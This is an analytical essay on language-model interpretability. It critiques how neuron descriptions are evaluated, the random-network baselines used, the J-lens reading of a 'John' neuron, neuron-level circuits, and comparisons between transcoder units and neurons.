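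A network in superposition would need the same step, which *Zoom In* never showed for the car-and-dog circuit. The neurons with several modes are therefore a good place to look for superposition. If their meanings are unrelated and later neurons reliably separate them, superposition would be a good explanation for those neurons, even if most other neurons have one role.

### Descriptions that have to predict

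Goodfire's agents do more of the research themselves than GPT-4 did in OpenAI's 2023 project. According to DeepTech, the agents look at a neuron's activations, propose a function, check its connections and design experiments. When a hypothesis doesn't explain everything, they look for counterexamples.

A different agent then has to use the description without seeing the neuron. This guards against the common mistake of finding a pattern in some examples and then counting the same examples as evidence for it. But a long description could still list dozens of separate cases and give good predictions without identifying anything that unites them. Tigges and colleagues call their descriptions concise, but it would help to know how accuracy changes with length. A neuron is much more readable if the first sentence of its description gives most of the accuracy than if the agent needs a page.

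In the detection test, a judge model gets a description of a neuron and a passage of text, and predicts whether the neuron will fire on that passage. The judge is right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages are random text. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the passages activate the neuron.

Random text makes this fairly easy. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, but its description says it responds to US states. If 2% of random passages mention a US state, a judge using this description would get every Colorado passage and 98% of the random ones right, for an accuracy of 99%. That is higher than Goodfire's average, even though the description is wrong about 49 states. If the comparison passages were all about Utah, Kansas and Wyoming, the accuracy would drop to 50%.

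The router may make the contrast even easier. In this model, many tokens in a random passage never reach a given neuron because the router sends them to other experts. A judge can then correctly predict that the neuron stays inactive, even though the router caused this and the neuron's own weights did not. Comparing passages that the router sent to the same expert would be a fairer test, especially since inneratom-ai found that routing accounts for much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in two other models.

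Also, when a neuron rarely fires, most of a judge's positive predictions can be wrong even at 95% accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 passages activate the neuron, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage would correctly pick 95 of the 100, but would also pick 495 of the other 9,900. Only 16% of its picks would be right. That figure is more relevant than the 95% for someone who wants to use descriptions to search a large body of text for a particular neuron's activations.

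The result also depends on what counts as firing. The 95% probably refers to activations well above the 97th percentile, where the paper's high range begins, or to random passages chosen because they have no strong activations. If any activation above the 97th percentile counted, a random passage of 64 tokens would have an 86% chance of containing at least one, assuming tokens were independent. The real chance is lower because related words cluster together, but the neuron might still count as firing on most random passages, and a judge could hardly tell them apart from the others.

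DeepTech describes a harder test from Cammarata's October essay. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, agents used the descriptions to write new texts that should activate the neuron and closely related ones that should not. The neurons activated strongly on 76% of the texts meant to activate them and 11% of the others. If there were equal numbers of each, accuracy would be 82.5%.

This is better evidence that the descriptions are specific, because "US states" would do badly on such a test. But the lower figure doesn't show how much of the 95% comes from easy comparisons, because the tasks differ. Writing a text that activates a neuron is harder than recognising one, so some of the 24% of failures may be due to the writer. But the 76% covers only the descriptions the team could evaluate. If the vaguest descriptions were among those left out, the true figure for random neurons would be lower.

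DeepTech also cautions that a description can predict many new examples and still not cover everything a neuron does. For example, if one in 500 of the Colorado neuron's strong activations belongs to the Tornado mode, a description that leaves out tornadoes would lose at most 0.1 percentage points on a detection test with equal numbers of firing and random passages. To catch this kind of omission, researchers would have to test each mode separately, with as many examples of the rare modes as of the common ones.

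### Replacing a neuron with its description

Detection asks only whether a neuron fires somewhere in a passage. The simulation test asks for its behaviour token by token. Its logic is as follows:

1. The researchers switch the neuron off and measure the damage to the model.
2. A judge model reads the description and estimates the neuron's activations.
3. The researchers put the estimates in place of the real activations and measure how much of the damage disappears.

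At high activations, the simulations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This measure is more useful than the correlation OpenAI used in 2023, because errors count only to the extent that the model depends on the activation.

The 73% is a share of the damage that the best possible simulation could repair, not of all the damage. If switching a neuron off did 100 units of damage and the best possible simulation could restore 80, then recovering 73% of that ceiling would restore about 58 units. Using such a ceiling is reasonable if the method has limits. For instance, a simulator that could give only rounded values would do some damage even with a perfect description. But readers need to know the ceiling to judge how well the description could stand in for the neuron.

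The simulator's task is demanding only if it must predict which tokens get a strong activation, as well as how strong each one is. If a neuron's strong activations are spread evenly between 4 and 6, and the damage grows with the square of the error, putting a constant 5 on each of those tokens would undo about 99% of the damage without any description. Nearly all the damage comes from replacing a large number with zero. Goodfire's phrase "token-by-token behavior" suggests that the simulator must also predict the tokens, and a comparison with a constant would show how much the description adds.

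The test, by design, provides little information about weak activations. A description could do well on it and still leave out the double-negative activations that Tigges and colleagues had to restore to recover the model's reasoning.

Replacing one neuron with a simulation is also much easier than replacing a layer. While the judge simulates one neuron, the others keep their exact activations and can compensate for some of its errors. If researchers replaced thousands at once, each neuron would receive input distorted by the other simulations. A network whose neurons each pass the test alone might therefore fail badly when all of them are simulated from their descriptions. Testing them all at once would come much closer to showing that the descriptions together explain what the model does.

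The most striking result is from the third test, in which agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Luck can't explain this, because if 1,000 new tokens came from the same source as the corpus, the chance that one would beat the record would be about one in ten million. DeepTech reports the same kind of result from the October essay, but says it happened only in some of the experiments. The writing agent there had no access to the neuron's weights or activations.

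Breaking the record shows that a description includes something that drives the neuron. It is weaker evidence that the description is complete or precise. A writer who knows only that a neuron responds to Colorado could fill a paragraph with Denver, Boulder, Aspen and the Rocky Mountains, more densely than any normal text does. That paragraph would probably break the record even if the description omitted tornadoes or wrongly included Utah. Very artificial text can also activate a neuron through unusual routes, as Geirhos and colleagues found for generated pictures in InceptionV1. The counterexamples in the October test help address this weakness, because an agent can't pass them just by piling up related words.

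### Dead salmon and random directions

All these tests measure whether a description fits a neuron. They don't show that neurons are special, since a description might fit an arbitrary unit just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why this is a serious worry. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photos of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the fish's brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photos. The researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

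Interpretability methods can go wrong in a similar way. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older language model, with random ones and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They found internal measurements that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations also had some success. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. A harder problem is a result that clearly beats chance but is no better than the same method achieves on a random network. The paper cites earlier work that found apparently interpretable features by training sparse autoencoders on random transformers, so this problem isn't specific to neurons.

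Even a random network contains something to describe, because random weights still keep different words apart. A random neuron in the first layer receives a different vector for each token, and a few tokens will happen to match its weights best. A description that listed those tokens would be true and could do very well at detection, but it wouldn't describe anything the network had learned. The simulation test is harder to pass this way if damage is measured as a rise in loss. An untrained model predicts the next token little better than chance, so switching off one of its neurons hardly makes it worse.

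Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines in their analysis of modes. One can make such a direction by taking a randomly weighted sum of all the activations in a layer and treating it as a neuron's activation. This comparison tests whether neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of them, which is the point in dispute. It doesn't test whether training produced the structure, because the model keeps its trained weights. Twenty random directions are enough for a basic test, because if there is no real difference, a neuron has only a one in 21 chance of beating all 20, just under the usual 5% threshold.

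A poorly designed comparison could still favour the random directions, because a single neuron with a very large activation can determine a random direction's top examples. Suppose a direction gives each of a layer's 4,096 neurons a weight of 1/64 or −1/64, chosen at random. If 320 neurons have activations of about 1 and the rest are near zero, their weighted sum will typically be about 0.28 in size. One neuron with an activation of 60 adds or subtracts 0.94, well above that level. The random direction's most extreme examples would then be that neuron's strongest examples, and they would look just as coherent. But at an activation of 6, the neuron contributes only 0.09, which is too small to stand out from the combined effect of the others. A fair comparison therefore has to cover the whole range of strong activations, not just the top few passages.

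The description tests also need a baseline from random directions. The neurons' 95% in detection would be strong evidence in their favour if random directions reached 60%, but almost no evidence if they reached 93%. Goodfire's abstract gives the 95% and the 73% without matching figures for random directions, so those two numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether neurons are the model's natural units.

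Even a good baseline doesn't guarantee that an explanation is the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. Many remained even when they accepted only circuits that reproduced the behaviour and had no unnecessary parts. For example, suppose a network has two neurons that always fire together, and either is enough to produce the output. One researcher could present the first neuron as the whole circuit, and another the second. Both circuits would reproduce the output, and neither would have unnecessary parts.

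The same redundancy can mislead the tests in Goodfire's paper. Switching off either of the two neurons would do no damage, because the other would compensate. Each would seem unimportant, and the simulation test would have nothing to restore. In a neuron with several modes, a role that other neurons can also fill would look less important than one they can't. Researchers could reduce this problem by switching off groups of neurons as well as single ones, though the number of possible groups is enormous.

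*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied and better targeted experiments for this reason. Many explanations may fit a narrow set of tests, and a broader set may rule out all but one. For example, if Colorado is the only US state in the test passages, "Colorado" and "US states" predict a neuron's activity equally well. Adding a passage about Utah would show which description is better.

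testingthewaters suggests a more practical standard, which is whether an explanation tells us more about the model's behaviour than just reading the prompt. None of Goodfire's three tests requires this. Anyone can see that a prompt mentions Colorado, so it is not much help to learn that the Colorado neuron will fire. The description becomes useful when it also tells us what the model does as a result, such as making "Denver" a more likely next word.

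## What a neuron adds to the model's output

Most tests of neuron descriptions are about what makes a neuron fire. In a study dated 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic (Shone through its fellowship programme), also looked at what neurons write to the residual stream. The study matters for Cammarata's claim partly because it comes from outside Goodfire, whereas Cammarata co-wrote the companion paper.

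A neuron always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which tries out neurons in safety work, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds its own direction whenever the context activates it. To describe what a neuron contributes, researchers have to translate that direction into words.

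### From a vector to a list of words

Their best example comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, according to *jspace-lenses*, a set of files for reading two open models. An output vector in the model therefore has 4,096 numbers too. The simplest way to read the vector is the logit lens, which multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This matrix holds the weights that turn the final residual stream into a score for every token. The logit lens works well near the end of a model, but it doesn't account for what the remaining layers do with the vector.

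Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes the remaining layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July. Applied to a neuron with output vector w in layer ℓ, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a prompt and calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would change the final residual stream, at the same token and at each later one. The result is a Jacobian, a 4,096-by-4,096 table of sensitivities.
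2. Average these tables over many token positions and 1,000 prompts. Call the average J.
3. Multiply J by w, which gives the average change in the final residual stream when a neuron writes w.
4. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary: scores = U J w.
5. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

When its activation is negative, the neuron most strongly promotes the words at the bottom of the list. Suppose w's scores are −3 for "John", −0.5 for "Mark" and 1 for "castle". An activation of −2 then changes the model's scores for these words by 6, 1 and −2, so the neuron makes "John" much more likely.

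Averaging over prompts separates a vector's general tendency from its effect in one prompt, but it also hides effects that depend on context. If a vector raises "John" by 10 on one prompt in a hundred and does nothing on the others, its average effect is 0.1.

A top word proves little by itself, because even a meaningless vector has one. Among 100,000 independent random scores, the highest is typically more than four standard deviations above the average. But Gurnee and colleagues showed that the directions affect the model's answers. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

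Gurnee and colleagues found the lens's readings noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic version covers only concepts that fit in one token. *Circuits Updates*, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), reports that some token positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the bad groups. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2, and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. These problems matter less for the best-known neuron in Shone and Dunlap's study, because it is in layer 28 of 32, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree closely in a model's last several layers.

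### John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases its activation is negative, so it adds −w to the residual stream, and the J-lens translates −w as "John". The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

The neuron supplies the word "John" for inputs about both hacking software and the New Testament. Someone who looked only at those inputs would probably call it polysemantic. The output gives the better explanation here because it also predicts new cases. If the neuron supplies "John" in general, it should help when the answer is John Lennon and be inactive when the question is about the author of the second Gospel, Mark. Explaining the neuron as "passwords and Gospels" predicts neither result. Two facts can't establish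 that the neuron behaves this way, but the prediction is easy to test.

The rest of the model can't use this neuron to tell the two Johns apart, either. Since w is fixed, the neuron's signal to later layers differs only in strength between the two cases. The information that distinguishes the apostle from the software has to come from elsewhere in the residual stream.

The inputs still matter for some purposes. Someone monitoring a model for signs of hacking learns little from being told that a neuron means "John", and would want to know that it also fires on Bible questions.

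Judging by outputs can also be too lenient. Every pole has a single output direction, so if each direction counted as one job, every pole in every network would pass, however tangled the network was. The test is useful only if it asks whether the direction itself combines unrelated concepts. Of the four neurons below, only the second is real:

| What activates the neuron | What it makes more likely | Jobs, judged by inputs | Jobs, judged by outputs |
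|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | "Denver" | One | One |
| A password tool and a Gospel | "John" | Two | One |
| Colorado | "Denver" and "broccoli" | One | Two |
| A password tool and a Gospel | "John" and "broccoli" | Two | Two |

A neuron that makes "bank" more likely in passages about rivers and in passages about money promotes one token but arguably two concepts. The neuron's layer helps to determine whether its output represents a word or a concept. In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, abstract concepts give way in the final layers to directions tied to the next word. At layer 28 of 32, the "John" direction therefore probably represents just the word, and it makes sense for one neuron to serve two facts that need it. In a middle layer, the same direction might represent the apostle and help later layers recall things about him, which would make it much harder to explain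 why a password tool activates the neuron.

### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The invented neuron that writes "Denver" and "broccoli" would be such a case, but the "John" neuron is not, because it adds the same concept both times.

A model could work well with many such mixed neurons. Suppose ten neurons each raise the score for "John" by 1, and each also raises a different unrelated word by 1. Together they raise "John" by 10 and each unrelated word by only 1, so the model gives the right answer even though no single neuron's output is coherent. If superposition shaped neurons' outputs in this way, mixed neurons should be common. They are rare, which is good evidence against this kind of arbitrary mixing and supports that part of Cammarata's claim in a different family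 of models from the one he audited.

Shone and Dunlap's test doesn't confirm Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, because a neuron can fire in any number of unrelated contexts and still pass. The "John" neuron fires on unrelated inputs, and its result in Cammarata's audit might depend on whether the auditor looked at the next word, as the Titanic neuron's did with "boat". Shone and Dunlap offer an explanation for such neurons, but their 1% figure doesn't measure how common they are. Tigges and colleagues come closer to testing both a neuron's inputs and its effects, since they group its activations by what drives them and by what later neurons do with the result.

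The share of activations that come from mixed neurons can also differ from the share of neurons that are mixed. If 10% of neurons write mixtures but fire only a tenth as often as the others, they produce only about 1.1% of all activations. A sample of activations would then make the network look less mixed than a sample of neurons would.

It is also uncertain how much of a neuron's output the lens can translate. Gurnee and colleagues could account for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations with a small set of J-lens directions. The rest includes information that the model uses but is not disposed to put into words. A neuron might write "John" together with a grammatical signal, and the list would show only "John". Single output vectors near the end of Llama may be much easier to translate than whole activations in Claude. If the lens gave a usable reading in only 40% of cases,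 and 1% of all cases were visibly mixed, then 2.5% of the readable cases would be visibly mixed. That share is still low, but the share among the other 60% would be unknown.

The result is also compatible with superposition in the residual stream. The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so in Llama it has more than 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. They can't all be perpendicular, and Gurnee and colleagues describe them as a possible subset of the overlapping features that superposition predicts. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64, positive or negative. A neuron that writes "John" would then change the score of an unrelated word by less than 2% as much as it changes the score of "John", far too little to look like a second concept. Shone and Dunlap's test can detect a neuron that writes two things strongly,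 but not the thousands of faint overlaps that superposition relies on.

### Moving an output to another layer

Earlier studies had suggested that a model represents the same concept differently from layer to layer. If so, a direction that means "John" in layer 12 might mean something else in layer 20, and researchers would need a separate dictionary for every layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

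It is plausible that a direction keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, because a vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. But small changes could build up. If each layer turned the direction by 5 degrees, always the same way, then after 15 layers it would have turned 75 degrees, and its cosine with the original direction would be 0.26. At 2 degrees per layer, the cosine would be 0.87. A roughly constant meaning would therefore suggest that the drift is closer to 2 degrees per layer than to 5.

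Moving an output to another layer changes more than the coordinates. A vector that enters at layer 20 instead of layer 12 misses all the neurons in between that would have taken it as input, so its effect could shrink even if its meaning stayed the same. The test is therefore more likely to understate the stability than to exaggerate it, at least for outputs moved to a later layer.

This finding is in some tension with the case for the J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues designed to correct for changes between layers. In Claude, the J-lens gave readable results at depths where the logit lens didn't. Both findings can be right, because the first is qualified by "roughly" and "most layers", so the correction could matter mainly early in the model. The poor results on GPT-2 may also mean that models differ in how much correction they need.

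Cammarata wants to trace circuits through a network's own neurons. For that, the stability is at least as useful as the low rate of mixtures. If directions keep their meaning, a researcher can expect a vector to mean the same thing at both ends of a connection between two neurons.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Facts seemed particularly hard to explain by reading individual neurons, because no single neuron appears to hold a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths that could each be interpreted.

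Suppose "John" leads the next most likely answer to the Gospel question by 6 points, and 20 neurons each contribute half a point to that lead. Switching one off reduces the lead to 5.5, and the answer stays the same. Switching off 12 only ties the two answers, so it takes 13 to make the model wrong. A person could still read every one of these neurons. One might supply the name "John", another might respond to the Gospels and a third to apostles.

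Each of these neurons is a small, sensible piece of evidence for the answer. The ten mixed neurons above also produce "John" only as a group, but nobody could guess the answer from any one of them, because each writes an unrelated word just as strongly. Both networks spread the fact across multiple neurons, so the number of neurons involved can't show whether a network is tangled.

The significance of this relatedness depends on how the neurons were selected. A neuron that directly raises the score for "John" will look related to a fact whose answer is John, whatever else it does. Neurons that act earlier and don't directly raise the answer's score are better evidence. Comparing the important neurons with all the neurons active on the same prompt would also help. If 60% of all active neurons on a Bible question concerned religion, finding that 80% of the important ones did would be less remarkable.

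Readable neurons also don't make a fact easy to remove. The "John" neuron contributes to at least two facts, the Gospel's author and the name of a password cracker, and such sharing could let a model store more facts than it has neurons. Suppose each of the 13 neurons in the example contributes to 50 other facts. Switching them all off to erase the Gospel's author would then affect up to 650 other facts. The model would probably still recall most of those, since each would lose only one of the many neurons that contribute to it, but it might become less certain about the password cracker's name.

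## Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If researchers can read the neurons that recall a fact, they may not need to train an SAE or a transcoder to find out how the model recalls it, and could avoid the errors and artefacts these tools introduce. But a network might use patterns that no single neuron captures, and researchers who read only individual neurons would miss them.

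Cammarata would rather run experiments on a network's own neurons and circuits than start from a list of presumed features and design ever more elaborate ways to extract them. Leiphone reports that he also found SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Leiphone concludes that many celebrated SAE features may be artefacts of the tool, but breadth alone isn't enough evidence for that, because a unit that responds to all French text is broad and may still be real. It's also unclear how Cammarata measured breadth, or in which network.

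Cammarata's company, Goodfire, used to promote SAEs. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a desktop tool that used an SAE to read and control Llama-3-8B. Goodfire marked the demo as deprecated in February 2026, and the notice gives no reason.

### Tracing a circuit through neurons

One practical reason to prefer SAEs was that circuits built from neurons were much larger. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difference to the poor way earlier studies represented neurons. Those studies used the MLP layer's output, which is the sum of all the neurons' contributions to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, that output has 4,096 numbers, and a single active neuron can change nearly all of them, so a circuit made of those numbers may need thousands of parts to represent one neuron.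 When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the opposite. Their method for finding the responsible neurons, called RelP, works as follows:

1. Run the model on both versions and record how much each neuron's activation differs between them. Call the difference Δv.
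2. Choose the quantity to explain, here the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Call it m.
3. Replace each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on this input. For example, keep the attention pattern fixed.
4. In this linear version, calculate how much m changes per unit of each neuron's activation.
5. Multiply that rate by Δv to get the neuron's attribution score, Δv × ∂m/∂v, and average the scores over many sentence pairs.
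6. Keep the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and test the original model on new sentences.

Gated neurons need an extra rule because their activations are products. Suppose the two factors are 3 and 2, so the activation is 6. Removing either factor would make the product zero, so a simple gradient method credits each with the full 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the credit at each multiplication, which brings the total back to 6.

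Arora and colleagues judged the circuits by two measures, faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves on its own. If the full model favours the right verb by 5 points, the model with every neuron fixed at its average value favours it by 1, and the circuit alone favours it by 4.6, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. To measure completeness, they removed only the circuit. If nothing important lies outside it, the preference in this example should fall to about 1.

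Roughly 100 to 200 neurons were enough to control the verb, counting a neuron at two token positions as two, and at about 200 both measures were nearly perfect. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons. SAE circuits were no smaller for the same accuracy, even though the test favored them somewhat by letting a circuit include the SAE's reconstruction error as a single part, which can contain everything the SAE failed to capture.

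The result removes one argument for SAEs, but it doesn't show that the 200 neurons are readable. Even a tangled network could have a small circuit for a simple task, and this task is very simple because its sentences are built from four fixed templates. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues also needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

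### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons in a circuit have sensible roles with questions that require two steps. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first work out that the state is Texas and then recall Austin. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in a Claude model in 2025 with a cross-layer transcoder, whose units can write to several later layers. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a second model such as a transcoder.

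The researchers used RelP to identify 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying Austin. These matched the groups from the Claude study, although the model and the units were different.

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". On most of 50 such questions, a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. According to its description, that neuron responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

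This is good evidence that some individual neurons carry identifiable steps of reasoning. But the neurons are less specific than their group names imply. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One neuron for saying Austin has the description "words ending in 'un'". The model may combine several imprecise signals to get from Dallas to Texas and Austin, in which case a unit specific to Dallas would misrepresent how it works. Or several neurons may together carry a precise signal for Dallas, which a learned unit would recover.

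The researchers picked 23 of the 257 neurons (9%) by hand, partly because those neurons' descriptions made sense. The steering results show that these 23 readable neurons affect the answer, but not how readable the other 234 are.

### Transcoder units that match neurons

A transcoder has far more units than the layer it imitates has neurons, so one might expect most of its active units to be new. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski found that many of them closely match neurons. Each transcoder unit has an input direction, which determines when it fires, and an output direction, which it writes. They call a unit a neuron feature if both directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with those of the same neuron pole. (For some transcoders they used 0.6.)

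Such matches can't be due to chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1, and here two directions have to match the same neuron. But a neuron feature can still differ from the neuron it matches. At a cosine of 0.7, the neuron's direction accounts for only about half of the squared length of the unit's direction (0.7² = 0.49).

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features produce almost none of the transcoder's activity in the early layers, but more than half of it from the middle of the model onwards. In maps of the computation behind particular answers, neuron features make up at most 33% of the units in the early layers. In the last third of the layers, they make up at least 40% for every transcoder except one, which has about 38%.

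Neuron features account for a larger share of activations than of dictionary units, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as other units. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, they are 5.9% of units but produce 57.9% of activations. In the largest, they are 37.1% of units and produce 82.8% of activations. For example, if 9% of units fire ten times as often as the rest, they produce about half of all activations.

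This is the closest published support for the view that second models mostly recover what was already there, though only for later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the share may be low in early layers because the neurons there are more polysemantic. The share also depends on how the transcoder is trained. When they trained their own on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features produced only 13–25% of activations.

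Neuron features in that layer typically fire about a third as often as the neurons they match, on a subset of the same contexts, as if they were neurons with a higher activation threshold. But Cammarata reportedly found that SAE features were broader than neurons, so his finding may not apply to language-model transcoders.

Some earlier findings about learned units also hold for neurons. Anthropic researchers had found units in a Claude model that track the model's position in a line of text, which helps it decide when to break the line. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear units of this kind, seven of which followed the activity of a single neuron. They also looked at transcoder units that match a set of 28 neurons for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing these units' contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

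### Units that survive a second training run

If a transcoder recovers structure from the network, training it again from a different random start should recover much the same structure. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 and counted the units that had a close match in the other run:

| Units in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Neuron features among these | Others | Share that are neuron features |
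|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 | 48% |

Most units failed this test, and in the largest transcoder only about 2% passed. Neuron features passed much more often than other units, and at every size except the largest they made up most of the units that recurred. The largest transcoder had 22,000 stable units, close to the layer's 20,480 poles, which suggests to Shabalin and Piotrowski that bigger transcoders won't find many new stable features.

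The two numbers are close, but that doesn't mean the stable units are the poles. At the largest size, slightly more than half of the stable units are not neuron features, and the number that don't match a neuron rises at every step, from 2,200 to 11,500. These unmatched units are the best candidates for real structure that single neurons miss. They produce only about 3–6% of the transcoders' activations, but they could still matter for rare words and phrases.

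A second test supports neuron features more strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated how small changes in the layer's input affect its output, and compared this with how the transcoder responds to the same changes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone did just as well, while all the other units together scored about 0.05. The other units may help to reproduce the layer's output on ordinary text without responding to changes as the layer does. Failing to match those responses is a serious flaw in a tool for tracing causes, though the test covers only very small changes to the input.

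Part of the instability comes from training itself. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's two training set-ups, the units that didn't become neuron features often stayed near their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48. In the other, most active units moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting every unit near a neuron's direction. After training, 92% of units still had an input direction with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoder also trained faster and had fewer units that never fired.

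That experiment is weak evidence that neurons are special, since units seem to stay near many kinds of starting point. Stronger evidence is that neuron features turned away from their initial directions and towards neurons after a random start.

### How well the second model imitates the first

Explaining an SAE's units explains the original network only as far as the SAE reproduces it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer's residual stream usually made the model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs in several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

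Common ways of reporting the loss can hide this. Researchers often compare the damage from inserting the SAE with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2, the SAE raises it to 2.2, and zeroing the layer raises it to 12. The SAE then "recovers" 98% of the loss, although it has raised the model's loss by 10%, which is a large drop in performance for a good language model.

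This result isn't directly comparable to the 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues got by keeping only the strongest neurons. An SAE in the residual stream replaces everything the model carries forward at that point, while their ablation left the residual stream and attention in place. The models were also different.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made a more direct comparison. They kept only the strongest neuron activations in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, then measured how accurately these reproduced the layer's output and how much the model's predictions changed. Without any correction, the neurons did badly on both measures. Their error in reproducing the output was larger than the error from always using the average output.

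Keeping only the strongest activations can do worse than using a constant when weak activations cancel part of a strong one. Suppose one neuron adds 3 in some direction and 100 weak ones subtract 0.02 each, for a total of 1. Keeping only the strong neuron gives 3, which is off by 2, while a constant of zero is off by 1.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map to correct the pruned neurons' output. With the map, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, and the same pattern appeared in other models. The neurons still reproduced the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders did. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders capture has little effect on what the model does.

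The comparison may favour the neurons, because training rewarded the map for matching the original model's predictions, while a standard transcoder learns only to match the layer's output. The map is also a small second model, though it is much smaller than a transcoder. If the residual stream has a few thousand numbers, a transcoder with 262,000 units has well over a hundred times as many weights as the map.

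Neel Nanda, replying to Bushnaq in 2024, agreed that the loss of performance was real and easy to overlook, but thought researchers should judge SAEs by how useful they are for practical tasks. SAEs' results on such tasks haven't been impressive either. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which used SAE features for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and found that the features did no better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. When Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison of neurons and eight transcoders, the neurons did at least as well in every model.

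### Good scores on an untrained network

Researchers had preferred learned features largely because automated tests rated them as more interpretable than neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined such ratings by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers.

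In their main test, a language model wrote a description of an SAE unit. The model then received passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the unit fires on those tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped. For smaller models, the random copies scored lower.

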